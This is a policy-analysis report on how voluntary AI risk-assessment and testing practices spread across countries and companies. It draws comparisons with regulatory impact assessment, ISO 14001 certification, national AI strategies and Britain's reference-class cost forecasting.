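# Why voluntary AI risk assessment practices spread or stall across countries

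## What counts as spreading, and what can cause it

Governments, standards bodies and industry groups ask companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) to test their systems and assess what harm they might cause. Most of these requests are not legally binding. Companies routinely follow some of them anyway, but sign others and do little more. Their response to the same request can also differ considerably between countries.

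The pattern is older than AI. In 2003 Britain began to require reference class forecasting for large public projects, which means predicting a project's cost from the actual costs of similar finished projects. The American Planning Association urged planners in the United States to use the method in 2005, but it had still not caught on there sixteen years later, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked sixteen companies that had signed the same 2023 pledge and scored them from 13% to 83% on keeping it. The difference between requiring and urging could explain why Britain and the United States diverged, but the wording of the pledge cannot explain the differences among these companies, because they all agreed to the same terms.

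An AI evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. A developer might give a model access to a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in. A risk assessment is a judgement about harm. If the model can break in, the developer would ask who could use it that way, how likely that is, how bad the damage would be, and whether to delay the release until there are better safeguards. Assessments often rest on evaluations, but a company can do either without the other. For example, the first White House commitment was to red-team new models, which means attacking them on purpose to find problems, including dangers related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. Wang and colleagues split that commitment into three checks (testing by insiders, testing by outsiders, and the range of risks covered), none of which concerns what a company decides after seeing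 the results.

Requests of this kind vary in strength. Anyone can follow or ignore a recommendation, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST. A pledge, such as the White House commitments or those companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, has named signatories. A code of conduct, such as the G7's code for developers of advanced AI, lists rules for expected behaviour but is still voluntary. Law, such as the European Union's AI Act, adds penalties.

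A requirement can be binding without a statute, though. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* is a guidance document that sets out Britain's rules for judging public spending, but departments must follow it for any significant spending, and charities that bid for central government money may have to follow it too. The Treasury can insist on this because it controls the money. This makes it a gatekeeper, meaning a body that can require a practice from others who need its funds, its approval or access to its market. A large enough customer can also be a gatekeeper.

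### Adoption, implementation, survival

Adoption means formally taking up a practice by signing, endorsing or legislating it. Most research measures adoption because it is the easiest thing to count. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, assembled 602 policies that American states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. Their data show whether each state adopted each policy and in what year. The main database they used leaves out repeals on the ground that they are rare. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, complained that scholars know little about how practices spread at stages other than the decision to adopt, including implementation and enforcement.

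Implementation means carrying the practice out, and a country can adopt a practice without implementing it at all. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to more welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) cite this finding in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* and think it need not have been bad faith, since the poorer signatories may have accepted the norm but lacked the means to act on it. The Bennett School's *The politics of AI governance*, a research project at Cambridge, studies the same gap in AI policy by examining how far governments get from broad strategies to actual regulation and oversight.

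The gap is harder to see with companies, because they hold most of the evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where a company's own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. A company that guards its models well but discloses nothing about it scores zero for security. Only one of the commitments, on public reporting, had signatories promise to publish anything, so a low score is good evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promises, but weak evidence that it broke them.

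Another test is whether a practice outlives the government or market conditions that produced it. Britain's forecasting correction has lasted 23 years and several changes of governing party. The February 2026 edition of the Green Book still tells officials to adjust openly for "optimism bias" by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefit. The White House pledges also stayed formally in place after the next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but leaving an old pledge in place takes no effort from a company. Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at the end of 2024, a few weeks before the change of president, so we can't tell from their scores whether the companies kept doing what they had promised.

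### Why one adopter might follow another

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice changes the chance that others make the same choice. Simmons and colleagues define it for countries. Gilardi extends it to any jurisdiction and traces it to an older definition from sociology, which is broad enough to cover companies. All of these definitions require one adopter to have influenced another, so spread alone does not count as diffusion. Braun and Gilardi (2006) use "mechanism" to mean a plausible account of why that influence occurred. Simmons and colleagues identify four mechanisms: learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

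Learning happens when others' experience changes beliefs about what works. If policymakers are learning, measurable success in one place should make adoption elsewhere more likely. American states, for example, were more likely to copy children's health insurance programmes from states that had insured more children while keeping costs low. Success can also be political. Gilardi found in earlier work that, under some conditions, policymakers copy a policy more readily when the people who enacted it elsewhere went on to win re-election. The lesson may be wrong. When rich countries cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s, they gave strong weight to evidence that cuts helped growth and discounted evidence that larger public sectors did. Success is especially hard to show for AI risk assessment, because its best result is a harm that never occurs.

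Competition influences countries through what they stand to gain or lose against their rivals. A country acting after its own competitors do is good evidence of this, while general exposure to world markets is weak evidence. Developing countries, for example, were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main rivals for trade and investment had signed. People usually expect competition to lower standards, and the worry for AI is that a developer that skips a month of testing releases a month earlier. But competition can also raise standards, as when California sets strict environmental rules and other states and even other countries follow because its market is so large.

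Emulation is copying in order to look like someone. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) distinguish it from learning with the example of a child who avoids a hot burner after watching somebody touch it, and one who jumps off the garage roof after watching an older brother do it. The first child is learning from the act and its consequences, while the second is imitating the person. If emulation is at work, parties should adopt a practice soon after an admired peer does, whether or not it has worked, and some should adopt it even though they cannot carry it out, as with the labour treaties. The burden of proof should also shift from advocates, who have to justify the practice early on, to holdouts, who have to explain themselves once it is normal. Gilardi thinks this shift in debate is a better sign of emulation than any direct measure.

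Coercion means that a stronger party changes a weaker one's incentives. American states, for example, lowered their speed limits and raised their drinking ages under threat of losing federal highway money. Simmons and colleagues say that showing coercion requires identifying who applied the pressure and through what channel, and proving that this party favoured the policy. The adopters should also be the ones that depended most on that party. Even then the label can be misleading, since some governments seem to take loans from the International Monetary Fund partly because they want the conditions and like being able to blame someone else for them. A gatekeeper's condition also counts as coercion, although a company that already wanted to test may welcome it.

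### Acting alike without influence

Countries may act alike without influencing one another, because the same thing happened to all of them. One account of why so many economies opened up in the late twentieth century is that transport and communication became cheaper, staying closed became more costly, and each government responded on its own. The usual reply is that the pace varied a great deal between countries facing the same prices, but this shows that domestic conditions mattered, not that countries influenced one another. It is easy to mistake a shared cause for influence with AI too. Governments that wrote AI guidance in 2023 had all just seen the same chatbots reach the public, so we would expect similar documents even if no official had read another country's.

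*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments try policies without knowing at first how good they are. Governments learn from each other's experiments in one version and only from their own in the other. The results are similar enough that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that paid no attention to one another.

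Researchers usually try to tell these explanations apart with event-history studies. For each year, they take the governments that have not yet adopted a policy and estimate what raises or lowers the chance that each adopts it that year. Shipan and Volden did this for three kinds of smoking restriction in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. To deal with common causes, they controlled for each city's size, income, education and form of government, for smoking rates and tobacco lobbying in its state, and for the calendar year, to account for shocks that hit every city at once. They measured learning by the share of the state's population already living under a local restriction. They measured competition by the number of people in unregulated cities within ten miles, relative to the city's own population, because the city's restaurants might lose customers to those places. For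 emulation, they used whether the nearest bigger city had acted, and for coercion, they used state laws, including those that barred cities from legislating.

There was evidence for all four mechanisms. When each was tested alone, the odds of adoption were 49% higher when ten more percentage points of the state's population were under a restriction, and 14% lower when a city had three unregulated neighbours of equal size. State laws that barred local action cut the odds by 94%. A bigger neighbour's adoption roughly tripled a city's chance of following. With the other mechanisms in the model, this emulation effect fell to odds about 1.6 times as high, mainly because much of what had looked like copying was learning. The remaining effect faded within a couple of years, as one would expect of a fashion, while learning and competition held up better. Large cities learned more from others and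 copied less, perhaps because they have more professional staff.

The weak point is the learning variable, which records only that a city had the opportunity to learn. Shipan and Volden defend it because health researchers had found smoking laws effective and cities rarely repealed them. Most AI evaluations do not yet have such a record, so the same variable applied to AI would be close to a count of earlier adopters. The problem is common in diffusion research. Gilardi reports a review of more than a hundred studies in which geographic closeness was used to measure learning ten times, emulation eleven times and competition three times.

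He recommends placebo tests, which look for diffusion where there should be none. One team argued that laws against human trafficking spread because a crackdown in one country diverts trafficking to others, and found that the laws spread between countries with many road connections. The team then checked related laws that don't divert trafficking across borders by road, such as those on victim protection and money laundering. Road connections made no difference to the spread of those laws, so a general tendency of neighbours to act alike is unlikely to explain the first result.

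The channels through which policies spread can also change. DellaVigna and Kim found that until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a US state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Since then, the best predictor has been adoption by states controlled by the same party. That result barely changed when they controlled for voters' views and migration between states, though their findings are mostly descriptive and do not establish causes. The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a striking example of the pattern. Some states held out even though the federal government paid nearly all of the cost and they had more people who stood to benefit than the states that expanded. A practice that spreads along party lines seems most likely to fail when a different party takes power.

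### A threshold, with numbers

When companies influence each other's choices, two identical groups can end up in opposite states, with every company testing its models in one and none in the other. Suppose that testing a model costs a developer 10 and brings a private benefit of 4, say from catching faults early. Testing also brings a reputational benefit of 8 times the share of rivals who test, because customers come to expect tests once most companies run them. If *s* is that share, the net gain from testing is 4 + 8*s* − 10, or 8*s* − 6, which is negative until three quarters of rivals test. The last column adds a customer that buys only tested models and whose business is worth 6.

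| Share of rivals who test | Net gain from testing | Net gain with the customer's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 |
| Half | −2 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 6 |
| All | 2 | 8 |

Without the customer's requirement, it is stable for no developer to test, because the first to do so would lose 6. It is also stable for all of them to test, because any developer that stopped would lose 2. Companies with the same costs and values can therefore end up in either situation, depending only on where they started. With the requirement, the first developer to test breaks even and every later one comes out ahead. Any incentive worth slightly more than 6 would leave the first developer better off too.

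Whether testing survives after the customer drops the requirement depends on how many developers the requirement covered. If every developer had begun to test, each still gains 2 by continuing, so the practice survives. If the requirement had covered only half of them, the other half would never have joined, because they would have lost 2 by testing, and the covered half would now stop for the same reason.

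The good outcome is fragile when there are few developers. If one of four developers stops testing, only two of each remaining developer's three rivals still test. That is below the threshold, so all of them would do better to stop too. Simmons and colleagues describe the same pattern among governments, where strict regulation can hold until one competitor loosens its rules, for whatever reason, and the rest then have strong grounds to follow. Cities in the smoking study showed a milder form of this pattern, holding back from restrictions while their neighbours had none.

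Real developers differ in their costs and benefits. A company whose tests cost 3 would run them alone, and enough such companies could bring adoption to the threshold at which the rest would test too. A company whose tests cost 13 would never run them without a requirement, because the benefits reach at most 12. Developers also have to guess the private benefit until somebody has tried testing. A developer that estimates it at 1 instead of 4 will not test even if every rival does. Learning that the benefit is higher could change that outcome without any change in the rules.

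Faking is a bigger problem for this account. Suppose a company can falsely claim to have tested, at a cost of 1, without being detected. It loses the private benefit of 4 but spends 9 less than an honest tester, so it ends up 5 better off whatever its rivals do. Every company then signs and none tests. The customer's requirement does not help, because the faker also collects the 6.

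## What diffusion studies found: impact assessments, environmental certification and AI strategies

Almost every rich country now requires regulatory impact assessments, in which officials estimate a proposed rule's likely costs and benefits before it becomes law. As with an AI risk assessment, someone has to predict the consequences of a decision before it is made, and that person often wants it to go ahead. Researchers have studied why the requirement spread and how officials used it afterwards.

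### Regulatory impact assessment

De Francesco (2012), in *Diffusion of Regulatory Impact Analysis Among OECD and EU Member States*, traced how the practice spread across 38 countries: the 27 then in the European Union and 11 other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The United States adopted it first, in 1971, and by the mid-1990s only nine of the 38 had done so. Adoptions then came in two bursts, one after ministers signed an OECD recommendation on regulatory reform in 1995 and one after the European Commission introduced its own system of assessments in 2002. By the end of 2006 only Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta lacked the requirement.

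De Francesco used an event-history model, like the one in the smoking study, to find out what drove this. It covers 35 adoptions over 919 country-years in which a country could still have adopted, so the average chance of adoption in a given year was about 4%. He looked first at conditions inside each country. Governments that already had a freedom-of-information law were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year, a large difference given the 4% average. The chance also rose by about 0.1 points with each extra percentage point of GDP in government spending. De Francesco takes the first result as a sign that administrative reforms build on one another. He thinks spending matters because politicians with a large bureaucracy want more control over it.

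He then tested the effect of ties to other countries. A country was more likely to adopt if the capitals of earlier adopters were close to its own. Openness to trade made no difference, though it should have if governments were trying to spare their exporters the cost of bad rules. American investment made no difference either, which counts against the idea that American companies and their lawyers spread the practice abroad.

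The last version of the model included the number of years a country had belonged to a network of officials working on regulatory reform. The OECD ran one from 1995. A joint programme of the OECD and the European Commission, set up to help Central and Eastern European governments modernise, promoted impact assessment from 1996. The EU also had a group of national experts that met twice a year. Each year of membership raised the chance of adoption by about 0.3 points, and once the model included membership, distance no longer had a clear effect. Neighbouring countries may have adopted the same practice because their officials met regularly through these networks.

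That result is fragile because most OECD members are in Europe, so closeness and years of membership overlap heavily. Each looks significant when the other is left out of the model, but with both included, the effect of membership is only marginally significant. De Francesco prefers the network explanation partly because it predicts better, but the gain is small. His model makes about 6% fewer errors than guessing every year that no country would adopt, while the version with distance alone does no better than that guess.

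Membership isn't random either. A government that already planned to reform would be more eager to send officials to the meetings, and an OECD country's count rises by one every year after 1995 whatever its officials do at them. The model accounts for the passage of time, but a few dozen adoptions is a small sample for separating these explanations.

Peer pressure seems to have influenced the adoption of impact assessments less than the meetings did. The OECD published reviews of individual countries' regulatory systems. De Francesco calls these reviews a naming-and-shaming mechanism, although the country under review had to approve the report. Countries were no more likely to adopt impact assessments in the three years before or after their own review.

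All of these estimates concern adoption, and a government could adopt impact assessment without committing itself to much, because the term covers everything from a full cost-benefit and risk analysis to a simple checklist for officials. Radaelli (2005), in *Diffusion without convergence*, argued that European governments had taken up a common "bottle" and filled it with different wines. In some countries the practice may have existed only on paper. In others, officials called a basic estimate of a rule's administrative burden an impact assessment. Governments had adopted impact assessment for various reasons, and how they used it depended on factors such as their type of bureaucracy and how well they could handle conflicts over who gains and who loses.

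*How Context Matters* (Radaelli, 2004) describes how impact assessment differed between countries. In the United States, specialised agencies write the assessments and a central office staffed by many economists checks them. The main question is whether a rule is efficient. In Europe, ministries did the work, and their civil servants were generalists or had trained in public law. In France, Germany and Italy, they tended to treat an assessment as one more procedure to follow correctly. Denmark, where the government traditionally bargains over policy with organised interests, used impact assessment as another tool of negotiation. Officials in such a system may produce partial estimates for the parties to argue over without ever calculating whether the overall benefits justify the costs.

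In Italy the practice stalled. A motivated minister and a small group of advisers introduced it under pressure from the OECD, but businesses, civil society and academics took little interest. According to Radaelli's draft, Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg and Spain had also got no further than pilot projects. All of these countries except Luxembourg count as adopters in De Francesco's data by the end of 2006. Some may have made real progress in between, but the adoption dates don't show whether they did.

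Radaelli concluded that impact assessment needs outsiders who care about it. Britain's early version, and those of France and Germany in the 1990s, had a single group of supporters, such as business, and had serious legitimacy problems. He wanted academics, think tanks and campaign groups to challenge the government's numbers and publish their own assessments, but he saw very little of this in Europe. His argument largely applies to AI too, because if only the developer and a few officials read a risk assessment, nobody else can complain when it gets worse.

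People also disagree about what a good assessment is. An economist wants it to lead to an efficient rule, a civil servant wants to have followed the procedure, and a politician wants an outcome that the important groups can accept. Radaelli borrows a set of tests from the economists Harrington and Morgenstern that makes this disagreement easier to handle. A researcher can check whether the document contains the right parts, such as a baseline for costs and benefits. With more work, the researcher can compare the predicted costs with the rule's actual costs, or ask whether doing assessments changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored AI companies by reading documents, which takes the least work of these checks and is the least informative about results.

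The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2025* (2025) shows that EU countries have adopted impact assessment more widely than they review or enforce it. All 27 members now include it in an official strategy. In 22 of them, a body outside the ministry drafting a law reviews the quality of the assessment. Only 11 have a body that can send a poor assessment back, and only 10 governments have figures on how often ministries comply with impact assessment requirements. Italy now publishes such figures, while Denmark has none.

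The OECD describes the power to send an assessment back as gatekeeping. Even when it is used well, this power may cover only one stage of lawmaking. The European Commission generally assesses its own proposals, but the Council and the European Parliament can then amend them, typically without assessing the amendments.

Countries also differ in which effects they assess. TUAC's *Put people at the core of rulemaking* (2025), a trade-union response to the OECD's review, notes that only 10 EU members systematically test proposals against carbon reduction targets. A ministry can therefore comply fully with its own country's requirement without examining an effect that a ministry in a neighbouring country has to examine. Similarly, an AI developer could test carefully whether its model helps with cyberattacks but never test it for bias.

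### Foreign customers as regulators

ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body made up of national standards organisations, launched it in 1996. According to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), a company seeking certification must write an environmental policy, set measurable targets, put a senior manager in charge, train its staff and commit to obeying local environmental law, even where nobody enforces it. An outside auditor checks the arrangements at the start and again every year. Setting up the system and paying for the audit can cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

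The standard covers how a company is managed but sets no limit on pollution. Its designers assumed that a company with the right internal systems would pollute less. AI management standards, which some statutes now cite, rest on a similar assumption.

Certification spread quickly. In 1997, 52 of the 129 countries in the 2013 study had no certified sites, and Japan had the most, with 713. Within about a decade, only three countries had none, and China had more than 55,000. By the end of 2009 there were over 220,000 certified sites worldwide.

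*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) found that trade encouraged companies to seek environmental certification if their country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. The study used data on 108 countries over seven years to test whether trade lowers environmental standards, as critics of globalisation had expected.

Large buyers can play much the same role as a regulator. General Motors, Ford and BMW require their overseas suppliers to hold the certificate, and Airbus and Boeing have pushed it in their supply chains. An auditor inspects the factory, and a supplier that refuses certification risks losing the order. Environmental groups complain that world trade rules stop governments from restricting imports based on how they were made, but private buyers can set such conditions. Suppliers can then pass the demand on to their own suppliers. In Japan, certified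 sites were 40% more likely than others to assess their suppliers' environmental performance and 50% more likely to require specific practices from them.

*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* extends the earlier trade study by examining where this pressure works. The researchers scored each of the 129 countries on its exposure to foreign demand for every year from 1997 to 2009. They multiplied the number of certified sites in each export market by that market's share of the country's exports, then added the results. A country that sends 80% of its exports to a market with 10,000 certified sites and 20% to a market with 100 would score 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 100, or 8,020. With the shares reversed, it would score 2,080. They calculated a similar score for foreign investment, using the investors' home countries.

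They then estimated how these scores related to the number of certified sites in the country a year later. The model compares each country with itself over time and controls for total trade, wealth, adoption by neighbours and by countries with the same language, and certificates for an older ISO quality standard. Higher scores were associated with more certified sites, but only in countries with a lot of corruption. Where corruption was low, the association disappeared or turned negative. The pattern was the same for exports and investment, even when the model included both.

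The proposed explanation is that a foreign buyer cannot see how a factory treats its waste and so judges the factory partly by its country's reputation. If companies in that country can bribe inspectors, even a clean factory looks suspect, and an outside certificate sets it apart. A factory in a well-governed country gains less from the same certificate because buyers already trust the government to enforce the law. By this reasoning, an AI developer in a country with weak oversight would gain most from an outside audit, if its foreign customers cared about the result.

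If companies were simply imitating their trading partners, I would expect certification to spread regardless of how well the local government works. The contrast between corrupt and well-governed countries therefore favours the explanation based on buyers' demands. The evidence is still indirect, because the model includes trade flows and certificates but no record of what any buyer asked for, and it uses corruption as a proxy for poor enforcement of environmental law.

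Demand from abroad did the most to spread ISO 14001 in countries with weak governments. Some political scientists think companies join voluntary programmes and stay in them only when they fear that the government will otherwise step in, but this result suggests that pressure from buyers can sometimes replace that fear. Buyers need alternatives, though. A car maker can usually find another supplier of brake parts, while a company that wants one of the most capable AI models has only a few developers to choose from.

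Two studies link environmental certification to better regulatory compliance. Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined nearly 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without certification. Because cleaner companies may be more likely to join, the researchers controlled for each facility's compliance record and tried to correct for self-selection. An earlier study of 236 Mexican firms in polluting industries also found better compliance among adopters.

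Certification appears to have only a small effect on a country's pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, used data on 138 countries from 1991 to 2005 and estimated that a 1% increase in certification was associated with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, added that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's own regulations are, which may explain why researchers working in different places had reached different conclusions.

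Audits are the standard's main defence against companies that would take the benefit without doing the work, but they are imperfect. Some consulting firms both advise companies and audit them, and anecdotal evidence suggests that auditors rarely fail a company that is paying them. Campaign groups have criticised the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary programme for businesses, for having no outside audits.

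Activists have also tended to distrust programmes that trade associations run for their own members, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* cites King and Lenox's 2000 research on Responsible Care as bearing out the concerns about voluntary programmes. ISO 14001 has a better record, so an AI company's membership of a voluntary scheme should not count for much until we know how the scheme checks its members.

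### What national AI strategies agree on

Canada published what many regard as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had one. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025 and another 30 were preparing one. They excluded documents that were not in English or not publicly available, which left 74, including both versions where a government had updated its strategy.

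The researchers read each strategy for its goals, proposed approaches and endorsed principles, and built a list of codes from these readings. They then reread every strategy, marking each code as present or absent and copying out the words that supported the decision. They also grouped the results by year of publication to see which ideas became more common.

| What the strategy contains | Number of strategies, out of 74 |
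|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Fewer than 35 |
| Human diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
| A focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

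Faveri and Bhasin conclude that support for research and for ethical use has become a baseline for any credible strategy. Governments agree much less about commitments that would limit what they or their companies can do. Almost all of them endorse ethical AI, but fewer than half focus on legislation or name human rights as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts the language of ethics but does little to act on it. Some of the more technical principles, including explainability and reliability, appeared more often after 2020.

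It is less clear that governments converged. Faveri and Bhasin cite a definition of convergence that requires governments to start apart and move together, but the governments' most common goals, building capacity and becoming a leader, were present throughout the period. It seems more likely that governments agreed from the beginning. The sample may also exaggerate the agreement, since a government that publishes its strategy in English is probably writing partly for readers abroad.

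The larger difficulty is that a code records only that a strategy mentions something. Faveri and Bhasin illustrate their coding with the passages that put Spain among the supporters of AI research. One is a promise to foster collaboration between public bodies and companies, and another is a statement that several Spanish universities have created AI courses. A government that set aside a large budget for research would get the same code. France's strategy calls for discrimination impact assessments, which are close to the subject of this report, but the coding cannot show whether any French agency has carried one out. Coding European governments' policies on regulatory impact assessment in 2004 would have shown complete agreement, although several of those governments had only pilot projects at the time.

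A topic's absence from a strategy is also hard to interpret. National security appears in only 15 strategies, but Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments often put their defence plans in separate documents. Similarly, a strategy may leave out human rights because the country's constitution already protects them.

Governments can conflict even when their AI strategies agree. The 59 strategies that aim at leadership in AI cannot all succeed. Kenya wants to become Africa's leading AI hub, and another African government with the same ambition would be its rival. Two governments with the same strategy text might therefore treat a safety test in opposite ways, one using it to win customers' trust and the other dropping it to save time.

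Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with regional ones. African Union members matched their regional strategy most closely, with only two national goals missing from it. EU members mostly agreed with the European Commission about skills and economic ambition but put less emphasis on diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared some broad ethical commitments with their regional strategy but differed from it on much of the rest, perhaps because it is more a declaration of values than a plan. A close match does not show who influenced whom, because a regional body could have led its members or collected ideas they had already written down.

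Counting codes by year cannot show why the documents are alike. The arrival of chatbots can explain at most part of the similarity, because 68 of the 95 countries had published a strategy by the end of 2022, only weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Earlier advances in machine learning could still be a common cause, and most of the mechanisms of diffusion also remain possible.

The Bennett School project at Cambridge is meant to address this question by studying how the features of AI policies, and of the countries that adopt them, affect the policies' spread. Its public description doesn't report any findings. A direct test could follow De Francesco's method, since the publication dates of the 95 strategies are known. Researchers could check whether governments tended to publish soon after their trading partners did, or soon after their officials had joined an international network on AI.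 They could also run a placebo test, like the one on trafficking laws, using an unrelated kind of document such as national tourism strategies.

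## Correcting cost forecasts: required in Britain, recommended in the United States

The results of cost forecasting are easier to judge than those of impact assessment or an AI strategy, because researchers can compare the estimate with what the finished project cost. Britain's 2003 requirement and the 2005 American recommendation are therefore useful to compare.

Planners underestimate costs for two main reasons. Optimism bias is an honest mistake, in which people think hard about how their own project should go and too little about how similar projects went. (Auditors of hiring software use "bias" differently, to mean unequal treatment of groups.) Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate. A city that wants a tramway may submit a low figure because it expects the government to turn down the real one. Honest planners should welcome better data, but those who understate costs on purpose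 will look for a way around it.

The British Treasury uses "optimism bias" to mean the percentage by which the final cost exceeds the estimate, whatever the cause, so officials can correct an estimate without accusing anyone of lying.

### How the correction works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined reference class forecasting in 1979, and the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later applied it to transport. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out three steps for the British transport department. Planners first choose a group of similar finished projects, the reference class, which should be narrow enough for a fair comparison but large enough for statistics, normally at least ten projects. They then work out how often and by how much costs in that group exceeded estimates. Finally, they place the new project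 within that distribution and add enough money, called an uplift, to reduce the risk of an overrun to a level they can accept.

The 2004 guidance drew on 172 earlier road projects, 128 of them British, and gave roads an uplift of 15% for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 32% for an 80% chance. For a motorway estimated at £100 million, a government would budget £115 million if it accepted a 50% chance of an overrun, or £132 million if it accepted only a 20% chance. The lower figure suits a government paying for many roads, which can use savings on one to cover overruns on another, while a town building a single road with no other money needs the higher one.

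Consultants later recalculated the uplifts from a much larger collection of projects in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). Their uplifts for British roads were 18% and 37%, which would raise the two motorway budgets to £118 million and £137 million. The figures for roads worldwide were 16% and 47%. The consultants recommended the British figures for road costs because most of their tests showed that British overruns followed a different pattern.

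The consultants also calculated uplifts for earlier stages of planning. At the first outline of a British road, the uplift for 80% confidence is 98%, which would raise a £100 million estimate to £198 million. The uplift for an even chance is still only 18%. The consultants suggest that a typical road changes little between the outline and final approval, but a few change so much in scope that the first estimate becomes almost useless.

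The choice of reference class can change a cost forecast substantially. The 2004 guidance, based on 46 projects, set an uplift of 40% for railways to have an even chance of staying within budget. A second version, based on 355 projects, lowered it to 19%. For a railway estimated at £100 million, a team would have budgeted £140 million under the first version and £119 million under the second.

### A Treasury rule and a professional recommendation

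Britain measured its past forecasting errors before it required a correction. While revising the Green Book, the Treasury hired an engineering consultancy to find out how far the costs of large projects had differed from their estimates. Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) began with 80 projects from the previous 20 years and found enough information on 50, each worth more than £40 million. On average, they had cost 38% more than planned. A few very large overruns raised that average, and the median was 19%. The consultants blamed poor business cases more than anything else. On several occasions, they also found evidence that sponsors had aimed for the figure they needed for approval.

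According to Park, the 2003 rule covered Treasury projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million. The rule was simpler than the full three-step method. For officials with no better evidence of their own, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives percentage uplifts for broad types of project, based on Mott MacDonald's results. Standard civil engineering, for example, started at 44%, which officials could reduce towards 3% by showing that they had managed the risks well. Other studies had found smaller overruns, but Mott MacDonald set the starting figures high as a precaution. In 2004, Flyvbjerg provided separate reference classes for transport planners.

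A sponsor who wanted a low figure could therefore still argue for a small uplift. Ten years after the rule took effect, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) described over-optimism as widespread. It drew on the office's past reports, so some of the projects may have predated the rule.

The correction has survived partly because British officials maintain it. The transport department paid for the 2020 update and then had outside academics check it (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021, *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*). The Treasury shortened the Green Book by 40% in February 2026 (Dunton, 2026, *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*) but kept the instruction to adjust for optimism.

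In the United States, a professional body, the American Planning Association, advised planners to add reference class forecasting to their traditional methods and never to rely on engineering methods alone. Park's American sample suggests that this advice had little effect on large projects. The sample includes nearly every big transport project of the period that had to file a federal financial plan and had complete records, and all of them used Monte Carlo simulation instead. In that method, planners typically give a range for each cost, and a computer draws from the ranges thousands of times to show how the total varies. If the planners' ranges are too optimistic, the total will be too. Park does not count how many planners on smaller projects followed the advice.

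Park writes that the European Union, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands followed Britain in requiring the method. That list is probably too long. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) name only Denmark as having quickly followed the British mandate in *Reference class forecasting*, a critical review of 61 articles. They say the other five countries, along with Australia and South Africa, have used the method on individual projects. If they are right, the mandate spread only to Denmark. Flyvbjerg wrote the British guidance with COWI, a Danish consultancy, so Danish officials could easily have learned about it, though I have no evidence that this is why Denmark acted.

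Norway could not have copied its main safeguard from Britain, because Norway's is older. Since 2000, outside consultants have had to review the cost estimates for the largest state projects before parliament votes on the money. They can challenge the whole estimate, whereas Britain gave officials a percentage to add to it. In 2005, the Norwegian government added a review at an earlier stage of projects, which examines whether the project is the right one to build.

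### Overruns before and after the rule

Park compared 39 British transport projects with Mott MacDonald's earlier sample and with 68 American transport projects. All the newer projects gained approval after 2003, finished before 2019 and cost more than $100 million. The average British overrun was 5%, compared with 38% before the rule. British officials had set budgets they expected to meet half the time and met 62% of them, while American officials had set budgets they expected to meet 70% of the time and met 53%.

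| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0% |
| Range of outcomes | −58% to 176% | −33% to 127% |

Park concludes that reference class forecasting delivered its promised success. I think the data support something weaker.

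The fall from 38% to 5% is hard to interpret because the two averages were measured differently. Mott MacDonald mostly measured overruns from an outline business case, which is an early plan, and left contingency (money set aside for surprises) out of the estimate where it could. Park measured from the approval of construction, after engineers had finished the design, and included contingency. If a project has an estimate of £100 million, a contingency of £15 million and a final cost of £120 million, its overrun is 20% without the contingency but only about 4% with it.

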